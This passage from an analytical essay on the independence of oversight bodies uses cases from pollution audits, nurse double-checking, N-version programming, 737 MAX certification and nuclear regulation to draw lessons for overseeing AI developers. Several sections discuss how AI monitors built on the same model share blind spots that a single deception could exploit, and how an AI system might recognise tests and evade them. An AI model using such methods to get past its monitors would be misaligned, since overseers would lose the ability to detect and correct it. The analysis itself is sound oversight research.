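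The experiment therefore doesn't show that a central fund by itself would cut false reports by 81 per cent. Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the changes would work alone, since a plant that still chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one. AI companies commonly choose their outside evaluators too. If Alder kept choosing its own tester, it could pick a lenient one even if it paid into a common fund.

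Because the colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, their re-checks could expose an invented reading but not a fault in the method. A second institute that only reran Heron's 400 assignments would have the same weakness.

### Whether a second checker helps

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug dose, even though nurses, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, generally have no motive to lie about it. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested the practice on 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. They randomly assigned each pair to single or double checking, then had the pair treat a simulated patient in a scenario with planted drug errors.

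*Independent Double Checks*, a guide from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, reports that a single check caught a wrong vial 54 per cent of the time and a double check caught it every time. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, single checks caught 9 per cent of errors (two of 22 pairs) and double checks 33 per cent (seven of 21), though these numbers are small. Four of the pairs assigned to single checking checked twice anyway, which may have made double checking look less useful than it was.

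The two errors called for different kinds of checking. Anyone who compares the vial with the order can see that the vial is wrong. The weight-based error was in the prescription itself, so a syringe could match the prescription and still hold the wrong dose. An agency that checks whether Heron's certificate follows the published standard is making the first kind of check, so it will not discover that the standard is too weak.

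How the second person learns of the first person's answer also matters. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the order without knowing what the first nurse found, and then they compare results. In a primed check, the first nurse might hold up a syringe, say it contains five units of insulin and ask for confirmation. The second nurse then expects five units and is more likely to see them. ISMP mentions a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, while three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

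Even a detailed rule may not get people to check independently. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital. Its policy required independent double checks for most drugs and explained each step. Of the 3,563 observed doses that required an independent check, 36 received one and 3,296 received a primed check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without, including minor departures from instructions.

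This study was observational, and the 231 doses that went without a full double check may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The 36 independent checks were also too few to judge whether independence helps. The observers did see fewer errors when double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it (29 per 100 doses against 37). Less experienced nurses chose to do so more often. They may have been asking a real question, which a colleague would take more seriously than a routine request for a signature.

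*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a trial published in March 2026, came closer to testing independence. Across 41 two-hour simulations with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals each used both methods. Independent double checks caught 77.7 per cent of errors, compared with 66.3 per cent for single checks. The double-check rate was below the 89 per cent expected if two nurses each missed 33.7 per cent of errors independently, since both would then miss only about 11 per cent (0.337²).

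| Nurses' clinical experience | Single check | Independent double check | Two checks, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |
| Under five years | 73% | 67% | 93% |

Experienced nurses came close to the theoretical figure, while early-career nurses gained nothing measurable from a second check. The calculation in the last column is rough, because some errors are harder to spot than others. But the trial also found that early-career nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair, which is a direct sign of reduced effort.

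One likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because someone else shares the task. Psychologists call the resulting drop in effort social loafing, and Sagan calls it shirking. Unlike priming, it can affect a nurse who has heard nothing about the first result.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured social loafing in 36 people, nearly all students, at a simulated chemical plant. One of their tasks was to supervise an automatic controller, which they could check on each of 144 occasions by opening two readings. Some worked alone. Others learned that a partner at the next desk was doing the same checks and that only the team's result would count. People working alone made 112 full checks on average, while those with a partner made 85.

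The pairs covered 125 of the 144 occasions, counting an occasion as covered if either partner checked it. That was not significantly better than one person alone, though an experiment this small could miss a modest advantage. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and skipped occasions at random, the pairs would have covered about 137. The partners' checks overlapped no more than chance would predict, so the shortfall came mainly from partners checking less often.

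*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested a remedy with a similar task, in two experiments that compared people working alone with people who shared the monitoring. Those who shared it and expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer failures, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When they expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and a pair outperformed one person. This favours scoring each AI oversight body on what it finds for itself. If the only record is whether a dangerous model got past all four, a body that contributed nothing gets the same score as one that did all the work.

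Loafing may be worse outside the laboratory. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, an article about a later experiment by Cymek, points out that participants who know someone is watching are unlikely to slack off the way they might at work.

The evidence from working hospitals is mixed. *Double checking the administration of medicines*, a review of research up to October 2010, found only one randomised trial in a clinical setting, and it recorded a significant fall in errors. But *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article by researchers in Hospital + Healthcare, cites a study of 4,417 children over 40 months after a hospital dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase. This is some evidence that the checks did little, but 4,417 patients are too few to rule out a small increase in rare disasters,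 which many AI safeguards are meant to prevent.

Better instructions may help more than another person. ISMP describes a simulation in which a second nurse with a general checklist caught 15 per cent of cases where a drug was about to go to the wrong patient. With a checklist that said to verify the patient's identifiers, the nurse caught 80 per cent. ISMP also warns that a badly designed label can mislead both checkers, even if they work independently, because both read it. A second checker is much more likely to catch an arithmetic slip, since two people seldom make the same random slip.

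### Separately written programs

Engineers have tried to avoid shared mistakes by having different people solve the same problem independently. In N-version programming, several programmers each write their own version of a program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the versions rarely making the same mistake.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently, using 27 versions that programmers had written separately to the same specification. Ghanem (2026) recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places, even when they don't copy each other.

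Ghanem explains the effect with a formula based on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. He applies it to a program's builder and its tester, but it works equally well for two examiners looking for dangerous flaws. Let *a* and *b* be their chances of missing the flaw in a particular case, and suppose neither influences the other. Averaged over all cases, the chance that both miss it is

E[*ab*] = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*).

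The first term on the right is the product of their average miss rates, as in the simple calculation for independent checkers. The second is the covariance, which is positive when cases that are hard for one examiner tend to be hard for the other.

For example, suppose each examiner misses 1 per cent of flaws in the easy nine-tenths of cases and 41 per cent in the hard tenth, or 5 per cent overall. About 1.7 per cent of flaws then get past both examiners (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²), nearly seven times the 0.25 per cent obtained by multiplying their averages, even though they never communicate. In the beta-factor model, such failures count as having a shared cause, which here is that both examiners find the same cases hard.

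The covariance can also be negative. If the second examiner uses a different method and struggles with a different tenth of cases, both examiners miss only about 0.09 per cent of cases, fewer than if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Miller, whom Ghanem also cites, showed that deliberately using different methods could in principle achieve this.

A less accurate examiner can therefore be the better second choice. If the first examiner misses 5 per cent of flaws and the second independently misses 10 per cent, both miss 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.10). With the more accurate second examiner, who has the same weaknesses as the first, both miss 1.7 per cent. An authority that hires the four bodies with the best individual test scores could easily end up with a worse combination.

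### AI tools with the same blind spots

The failures of different language models are likely to have high covariance, because many models learn from overlapping text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs that nine leading models wrote. At least 62 per cent of the programs were vulnerable to attack, and the models made broadly the same kinds of coding error. The analysis does not show that two models fail on the same task, because they could make the same kind of error on different tasks.

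In 2025, Goel and others tested more directly whether models share weaknesses, by measuring how much more often they make the same mistakes than chance would produce. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this because two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree on most answers just by both being right. According to Ghanem, Goel and others found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and they argued that this undermines using models to oversee other models. Ghanem also reports that two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial overlap in the agents' failures.

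These findings make it plausible that a model would miss faults in work by a similar model, but nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems from one family fail together when they build, defend and test the same software. Ghanem calls the claim that they do a hypothesis and proposes a way to test it. The tester looks for some flaws that the builder produced and others that someone planted independently. If it misses 30 per cent of the builder's flaws but only 10 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is three, which indicates correlated failure. A ratio of one would indicate independence.

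The same problem could arise among Heron's four overseers. They might all use the same commercial model: the testing institute to write its assignments, the certification body to read the transcripts, the licensing agency to summarise the certificate, and the custodian to monitor the running copies. If that model does not recognise fraud spread over many small, ordinary-looking payments, the assignments may never test for it and the certification body may miss it in the transcripts. The summary would then contain no warning, and the monitoring would raise no alarm. Anyone who found a way to deceive the model, including Heron, could use the same method against all four bodies.

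The usual tests of independence might miss this. Four bodies can have separate methods, managers and budgets on paper and still license the same model. Ghanem therefore argues that independence must be measured for each pair of checkers, not inferred from an organisation chart. Buying from different suppliers helps, but the suppliers may have trained their models on much the same public data. Tools that work differently offer more protection within their range. A program that checks a mathematical proof or enforces a spending limit does not depend on what a language model has learned to treat as normal, but it can check only what someone has specified.

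Human reviewers do not automatically solve the problem either. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict first is primed by it, like the nurse who hears the dose announced. But giving up AI tools would mean losing an effective way to find flaws. Ghanem notes that in a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws without human help. It is sensible to keep using AI tools but vary them, and to have at least some people record their own judgement before seeing the tools' findings.

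### From factories and wards to AI oversight

The experiments used small tasks that people or programs repeated many times, and the researchers either knew the right answer or could measure it. Gujarat's scheme could pay auditors for accuracy because a college could return to the same pipe and take another sample. If the testing institute judges Heron unlikely to cause a serious accident, and six months pass without one, nobody learns whether the judgement was sound. Paying the institute for agreeing with other testers would be a poor substitute, because it would reward testers even when they all made the same mistake.

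Repetition also made dishonesty easier to detect, because auditors in Gujarat submitted about 13,000 readings over the two years, enough to reveal a suspicious cluster just below the legal limit. An agency that rules on a handful of frontier models a year would make too few decisions to reveal such a pattern. Infrequent decisions might reduce loafing, since a committee considering a major release is less likely to be bored than a student watching a machine that never fails. But the committee would also face commercial and political pressure that the students in Berlin did not.

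Another difference is that an AI system might deliberately evade checks, which a planted drug error cannot do. The closest parallel to an AI system that recognises a test is a factory whose managers know when the auditor is coming and run the filters that day. Duflo and colleagues acknowledged that factories could do this, and their re-checkers arrived unannounced.

The results apply most directly to parts of AI oversight that resemble the experiments. An authority could have a second institute repeat a random fifth of Heron's assignments without notice, or require the certification body's staff to read the raw transcripts before reading the testing institute's conclusions. It could also count the planted flaws that two tools both miss. The experiments offer much less guidance on whether twenty freight firms could cope if Heron broke down, because the licensing agency has no second reading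 to check its answer against.

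## Aviation: who designs, certifies, operates and maintains an aircraft

Aviation regulators have had to make large, uncertain judgements for decades, with lives depending on them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, separately approves the design, the factory, the individual aircraft and the airline before an airliner may carry passengers. Its rules also determine who may return an aircraft to service after maintenance.

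### Five approvals

A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves a design. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the FAA's standards, and the FAA has to find that it does. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes this certificate as the foundation for later approvals.

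The FAA then examines the manufacturer's factory and quality controls before granting a production certificate, which allows the manufacturer to build copies of the design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. The airline needs an operating certificate, and to get one it must show the FAA that it has suitable crews, training, manuals and maintenance. Whenever mechanics work on the aircraft, an authorized person must sign a record releasing it to service.

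| Approval | What it covers | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | FAA |
| Production certificate | The factory and its quality controls | FAA |
| Airworthiness certificate | One particular aircraft | FAA, or someone acting for it |
| Operating certificate | The airline | FAA |
| Release to service | The maintenance just done | An authorised mechanic, repair firm or airline |

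This division lets the FAA address one problem without disrupting the rest of the system. For example, it can revoke one airline's operating certificate while other airlines keep flying the same model. But although each approval addresses a different question, the FAA is responsible for four of the five. The manufacturer also does most of the testing for the type certificate, so capability measurement is largely left to the company seeking approval.

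The later approvals do not include a recheck of the design. An inspector deciding whether to issue an airworthiness certificate compares the aircraft with its approved design, so an aircraft built exactly to a dangerous design passes.

### Inspecting someone else's work

A mistake in some maintenance jobs, such as reconnecting the flight controls, can bring down an aircraft. US airlines must have a second person inspect such work. The federal regulation *§ 121.371 Required inspection personnel* (eCFR) bars anyone who did the job from performing the required inspection. The inspector must be qualified for the task and supervised by an inspection unit during the inspection.

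This separation of duties is dynamic, since a qualified mechanic may still inspect a colleague's repair. J. J. Keller's *Subpart J Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, a compliance company's copy of the neighbouring rules, shows that an airline's manual must list by job title who may perform each inspection. The manual must also include rules against colleagues outside the inspection unit overruling an inspector. A manager in charge of both maintenance and inspection can still overrule one, so the inspector's independence from management ends somewhere below the top of the airline.

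The rule allows an exception where a second person is hard to find. LegalFix's *§ 135.429 Required inspection personnel* reproduces the version for smaller operators, such as charter companies. This version lets the FAA approve procedures for a pilot to inspect a helicopter in a remote area when no other qualified person is available. Without that exception, a repaired helicopter could wait days at a distant camp for an inspector.

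An inspector can see that a bolt is missing but will probably accept work that correctly follows faulty instructions. The nurses who compared a vial with the order had a similar limitation.

### Accident investigators outside the department

Crash investigators may conclude that the FAA should not have granted an approval. In 1967 Congress placed the new National Transportation Safety Board inside the Department of Transportation, alongside the FAA. The board reached its own findings but relied on the department for money and administration, so its investigators might have to criticise the department that supported them. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made the board a separate agency from 1975. Congress stated in the act that an agency could not do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from other agencies.

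The board can investigate and recommend, but it has no stop authority. The FAA may reject its recommendations but must do so publicly. This makes the board weaker than a regulator, but it also means the board has no certificates of its own to defend. Its main limitation in preventing disasters is that it usually starts work after one has happened.

### Why manufacturers' engineers act for the FAA

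Certifying an airliner takes more specialists than the FAA employs. US law allows the agency to delegate examinations, tests and findings to qualified private individuals, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Many of them work for the manufacturer, whose engineers know the aircraft best.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report on the worst failure of this practice, still supports it. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities wrote the report. They observed that most aviation authorities delegate in this way and that it gives them a pool of expertise. In their view, even extensive delegation does not by itself compromise safety, as long as the regulator stays adequately involved.

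The safety record seemed to support delegation. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year. Better engines, training and air traffic control may explain much of this record, so it does not prove that delegation was safe. Still, with so few deaths, it is hard to argue that delegation regularly led to disaster.

In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which changed how it delegated work. Before that, it appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA the FAA authorises companies, and experienced companies appoint and manage the engineers who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA meant to leave routine, low-risk work to companies so that its own staff could concentrate on critical or novel designs.

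Boeing had about 1,500 such engineers. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, or one for every 33 Boeing engineers, and 24 of the staff were engineers. Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between the two groups, partly to reduce the number of enquiries reaching the FAA's specialists. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems. He told *The Seattle Times* that engineers under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He said "that check is no longer there".

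The Department of Transportation's inspector general and unions representing FAA engineers had warned about the new system before the 737 MAX entered service. In a report for the 2012 financial year, the inspector general found that some FAA offices were not effectively tracking or dealing with company staff who did this work badly. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no sound way to decide how many people it needed for oversight, and that its checks often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious risks. In February 2017 the unions objected to a plan that would shift effort from reviewing designs before approval to auditing them afterwards. They thought an audit was unlikely to find a dangerous feature, and pointed out that by the time one did, many aircraft with the flaw could be carrying passengers.

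### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the agency's rules let Boeing keep some parts of the MAX under older standards. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157.

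Both aircraft had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, had changed how the plane handled, and MCAS compensated by moving a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The software activated based on the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX had two sensors for this, one on each side, but MCAS used the reading from only one.

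That sensor gave false readings on both flights, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots pulled it up again, and MCAS pushed it back down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Comparing the two sensors would have shown that one of them was wrong, although not which. Boeing had included a warning to tell pilots when the sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the aircraft, and Boeing kept delivering them even though it knew this.

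Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with such a failure. Its engineers assumed that a pilot would take one second to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees a second, so the surface would have moved just over one degree (4 × 0.27) before the pilot stopped it. But in a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Airline pilots were at a greater disadvantage, because Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

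The Lion Air aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before it crashed. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the tail controls. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the switches, so the next crew did not know what had saved the flight.

The calculation behind the approval was also weak. A failure classed as hazardous was allowed a probability of at most one in ten million. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's analysis multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions, so the system itself had to achieve only one in ten thousand. The panel believed that the FAA guidance from which Boeing took the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight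 tests, not for relaxing a system's reliability requirement.

### What the FAA did not know

The sensor was a technical single point of failure, and Boeing was an organisational one in the certification because it supplied nearly everything the FAA knew about MCAS.

In 2013, a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA agreed to a company plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing feared that calling it a "new function" would bring more demanding certification and pilot training. Boeing later extended MCAS from high-speed turns to low-speed flight without updating some of the certification documents. In 2016, another engineer acting for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and false sensor data, the same problems that later led to both crashes. Nobody passed these concerns on to the FAA,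 and no rule required it.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent, according to inspector general figures that the committee cites. The safety documents for MCAS were among those the FAA first kept and then delegated.

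PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summarised the Joint Authorities Technical Review as finding that Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots. The review itself gives a less simple account. The FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but Boeing had spread the description over several documents, and different parts reached groups that were not in contact with each other. The FAA's engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the tail. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully know about the system either.

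Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether the party a barrier is meant to restrain can supply everything needed for its own approval. Boeing very nearly could, even though the FAA, not Boeing, issued the type certificate and could refuse to do so. That power was of little use against a danger the FAA could not see. Outside evaluators of AI systems may face the same difficulty when a developer decides which internal information to show them.

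Boeing also paid and supervised the engineers who acted for the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of those who answered perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Senior FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. In a later, wider survey, 56 per cent of respondents from the FAA's certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to take part responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

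The two investigations drew different conclusions from this. The joint review, which the FAA commissioned and whose panel included FAA staff, stressed poor communication and too few experienced engineers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose report was written by the Democratic majority's staff, blamed regulatory capture. The difference affects the remedy, because hiring more engineers would do little good if managers went on overruling them. The evidence suggests that both problems existed, but it does not show how much each contributed to the crashes.

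Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification had followed the rules. Either a manufacturer can follow the rules, obtain every approval and still sell a dangerous aircraft, or the rules were broken and none of the later approvals caught the breach. In both cases, formally separate approvals gave little protection because they all relied on the same incomplete information.

The case cannot show how often delegation fails, or that the FAA would have done better by itself. The joint review's members believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but nobody can test that informed opinion. The House investigators looked only at Boeing's use of ODA, so their findings do not show whether other manufacturers had the same problems. They also cited Boeing's 787, another aircraft developed under ODA, which the FAA grounded in 2013 after battery fires.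 However, they accepted that delegation did not explain everything that went wrong with either aircraft.

The power to ground the MAX was more widely shared than the power to certify it. After the first crash, the FAA issued emergency instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying. After the second, China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded it before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. Each could close its own airspace without the FAA's consent. These independent regulators provided a real check, but only after the two crashes had killed 346 people.

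### Delegation since the crashes

The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), its account of returning the MAX to service, lists the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors. The *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), also from the FAA, explains that the agency decided it also needed an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

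The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command, as MCAS did. The FAA must approve each engineer a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and the company may not interfere with that engineer's work. For critical systems on airliners, the FAA must also check the assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates certain findings. Had that rule applied to the MAX, the agency would have had to examine the four-second estimate.

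Boeing still pays these engineers, however. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that some remained, particularly through decisions on pay and lay-offs.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The approved design included the bolts, so this time the error was in production, and the aircraft had received its individual certificate despite it.

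In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June, so it runs until mid-2028 unless the agency changes the terms. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it partly reversed those decisions, and Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

If FAA inspectors regularly found more defects in their weeks than Boeing's staff found in the alternate weeks, the agency would have reason to suspect that the company was being lenient. This would be weaker evidence than the unannounced re-checks in Gujarat, because everybody at the factory knows whose week it is and Boeing could take more care when the FAA is inspecting. The FAA could learn more by re-inspecting a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had already passed.

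## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons: separate regulators, custody and two-person control

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, grew out of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), an agency with a conflict of interest. According to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*, a 1954 law made the AEC responsible for producing nuclear weapons, developing civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Unlike the FAA, which relied on Boeing for information but was not trying to sell aircraft, the AEC was judging the safety of an industry it was also trying to create.

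### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

During the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had weak rules on reactor safety, radiation and the siting of plants. In public hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its rules for emergency reactor cooling. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters had their own reason to want this, since few people are reassured by a licence from an agency that is eager to grant it.

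President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate research and development agency both opened on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The president appoints the commission's five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The act let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

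Many other countries later accepted a similar duty under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996. Article 8(2) requires each member country to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 8(1) requires the regulator to have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. GSR Part 1, the International Atomic Energy Agency's general safety standard for governments, similarly calls for a regulator that is independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from anyone who could unduly influence them.

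Both texts require the regulation of nuclear power to be separate from its promotion, but they don't require separate ministries. Japan belonged to the convention while its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

That regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry, so someone who was strict with a power company might later be assigned to help it. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office, checked NISA's reviews of reactor designs, so Japan formally had two layers of review.

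On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its power and cooling, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). TEPCO and one of the regulators, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not order it to.

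The second check, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had failed much earlier. In the early 1990s it considered whether plants should have to prepare for a long loss of all power, decided that they should not have to, and asked the power companies to write the justification. A reviewer that gets its reasons from the company it reviews has no technical independence, even if the two have separate offices.

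Moving NISA to another ministry might not have prevented the accident, because the investigators also found that the regulators lacked expertise. The investigators warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough.

In September 2012, Japan abolished both bodies and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the Ministry of the Environment. The prime minister appoints its members with parliament's consent. A "no-return rule" restricts its staff from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear power, which weakens one motive for leniency. But most of the first staff came from the old regulators, so the culture could not change immediately.

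In November 2024, the new authority formally rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first such rejection since the reform. Stricter regulation has also had drawbacks. Every reactor had to pass a new review, and none ran for almost two years from September 2013, so Japan burned more gas and coal, which polluted the air.

### The American case for speed

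President Donald Trump cited this kind of cost as one reason when he ordered an overhaul of the NRC in May 2025. He wrote in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), that the agency had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without properly considering the costs of doing so. Of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, 133 were completed. Only two of those the NRC authorised later had entered commercial operation by the time of the order. Trump added that other ways of generating electricity also carry risks, including pollution.

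A safety regulator has an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an accident but rarely for a plant that was never built. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the largest operator of American nuclear plants, said regulatory delay was the industry's biggest problem. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* quotes his complaint that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones". But the NRC may not be the main reason the United States has built so few reactors. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that some experts blame the difficulty of financing projects that cost billions of dollars.

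The order changed the NRC's purpose, its procedures and its resources:

- The NRC's mission must include "facilitating nuclear power", and its licensing decisions must take account of benefits to the economy and national security.
- It must decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may continue.
- It must cut staff in a reorganisation planned with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, although some functions may grow.
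- It must reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who review the staff's work, to the minimum the law allows.
- It must revise its regulations within 18 months, working with DOGE and the White House budget office.

Trump cited a 2024 act of Congress that told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. A regulator can do that by working faster and dropping pointless questions, without having a stake in the industry's growth. But asking the people who judge whether a reactor is safe to also consider how much the country needs it brings back part of the AEC's conflict of interest. Congress could instead decide how much risk the benefits justify and leave the NRC to decide whether a particular reactor stays within that limit.

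The order also changed the agency's financial incentives. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, which Trump thought encouraged slow reviews. To enforce the deadlines, he told the agency to cap the fees it can recover. Once a review reaches the cap, each further question costs the agency money, so a reviewer who has a doubt late in the process would be under pressure to drop it.

### Two agencies under one president

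In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who had spoken publicly about its independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. ProPublica obtained records of a meeting that summer at which Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined the government through DOGE, told Energy Department staff to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". Cohen later became the department's chief counsel for nuclear policy. His remark shows that an official in the department that promotes nuclear power expected the NRC to follow its instructions, but it does not prove that the NRC has done so.

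A year later the Supreme Court removed much of the legal basis for resisting. It held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without a reason such as neglect of duty. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the Court left an exception only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". An agency that issues licences and enforces rules would probably not qualify. The case was not about the NRC, but the dissenting justices named it among the agencies they expected to lose their independence.

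*Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports Chief Justice John Roberts's democratic argument for the decision, which is that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people. Voters can remove a president whose regulator is reckless or obstructive, but they have no say over five commissioners whom nobody can dismiss. This is a good argument for knowing whom to blame, but it is less persuasive for risks that may take decades to materialise, because the president responsible may have left office long before.

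The president appoints the energy secretary, who promotes nuclear power, and can now probably dismiss any NRC commissioner. Wu and colleagues' method would therefore treat the Energy Department and the NRC as at least partly under common control, even though they are formally separate. The president's control is incomplete because the Senate must confirm new commissioners, Congress sets the NRC's budget, and courts can overturn unlawful licences.

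Ho Nieh, a former NRC inspector whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, denies that the agency has given up its autonomy. In June he said that "independence does not mean isolation" and argued that rising demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly (Acharya, 2026).

Independence also depends on having enough experienced people. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the White House's budget proposal would cut another 196 posts, or 7 per cent, which implies a workforce of about 2,800. The proposal would also cut funding for the inspector general's office, the agency's internal watchdog, by 24.2 per cent.

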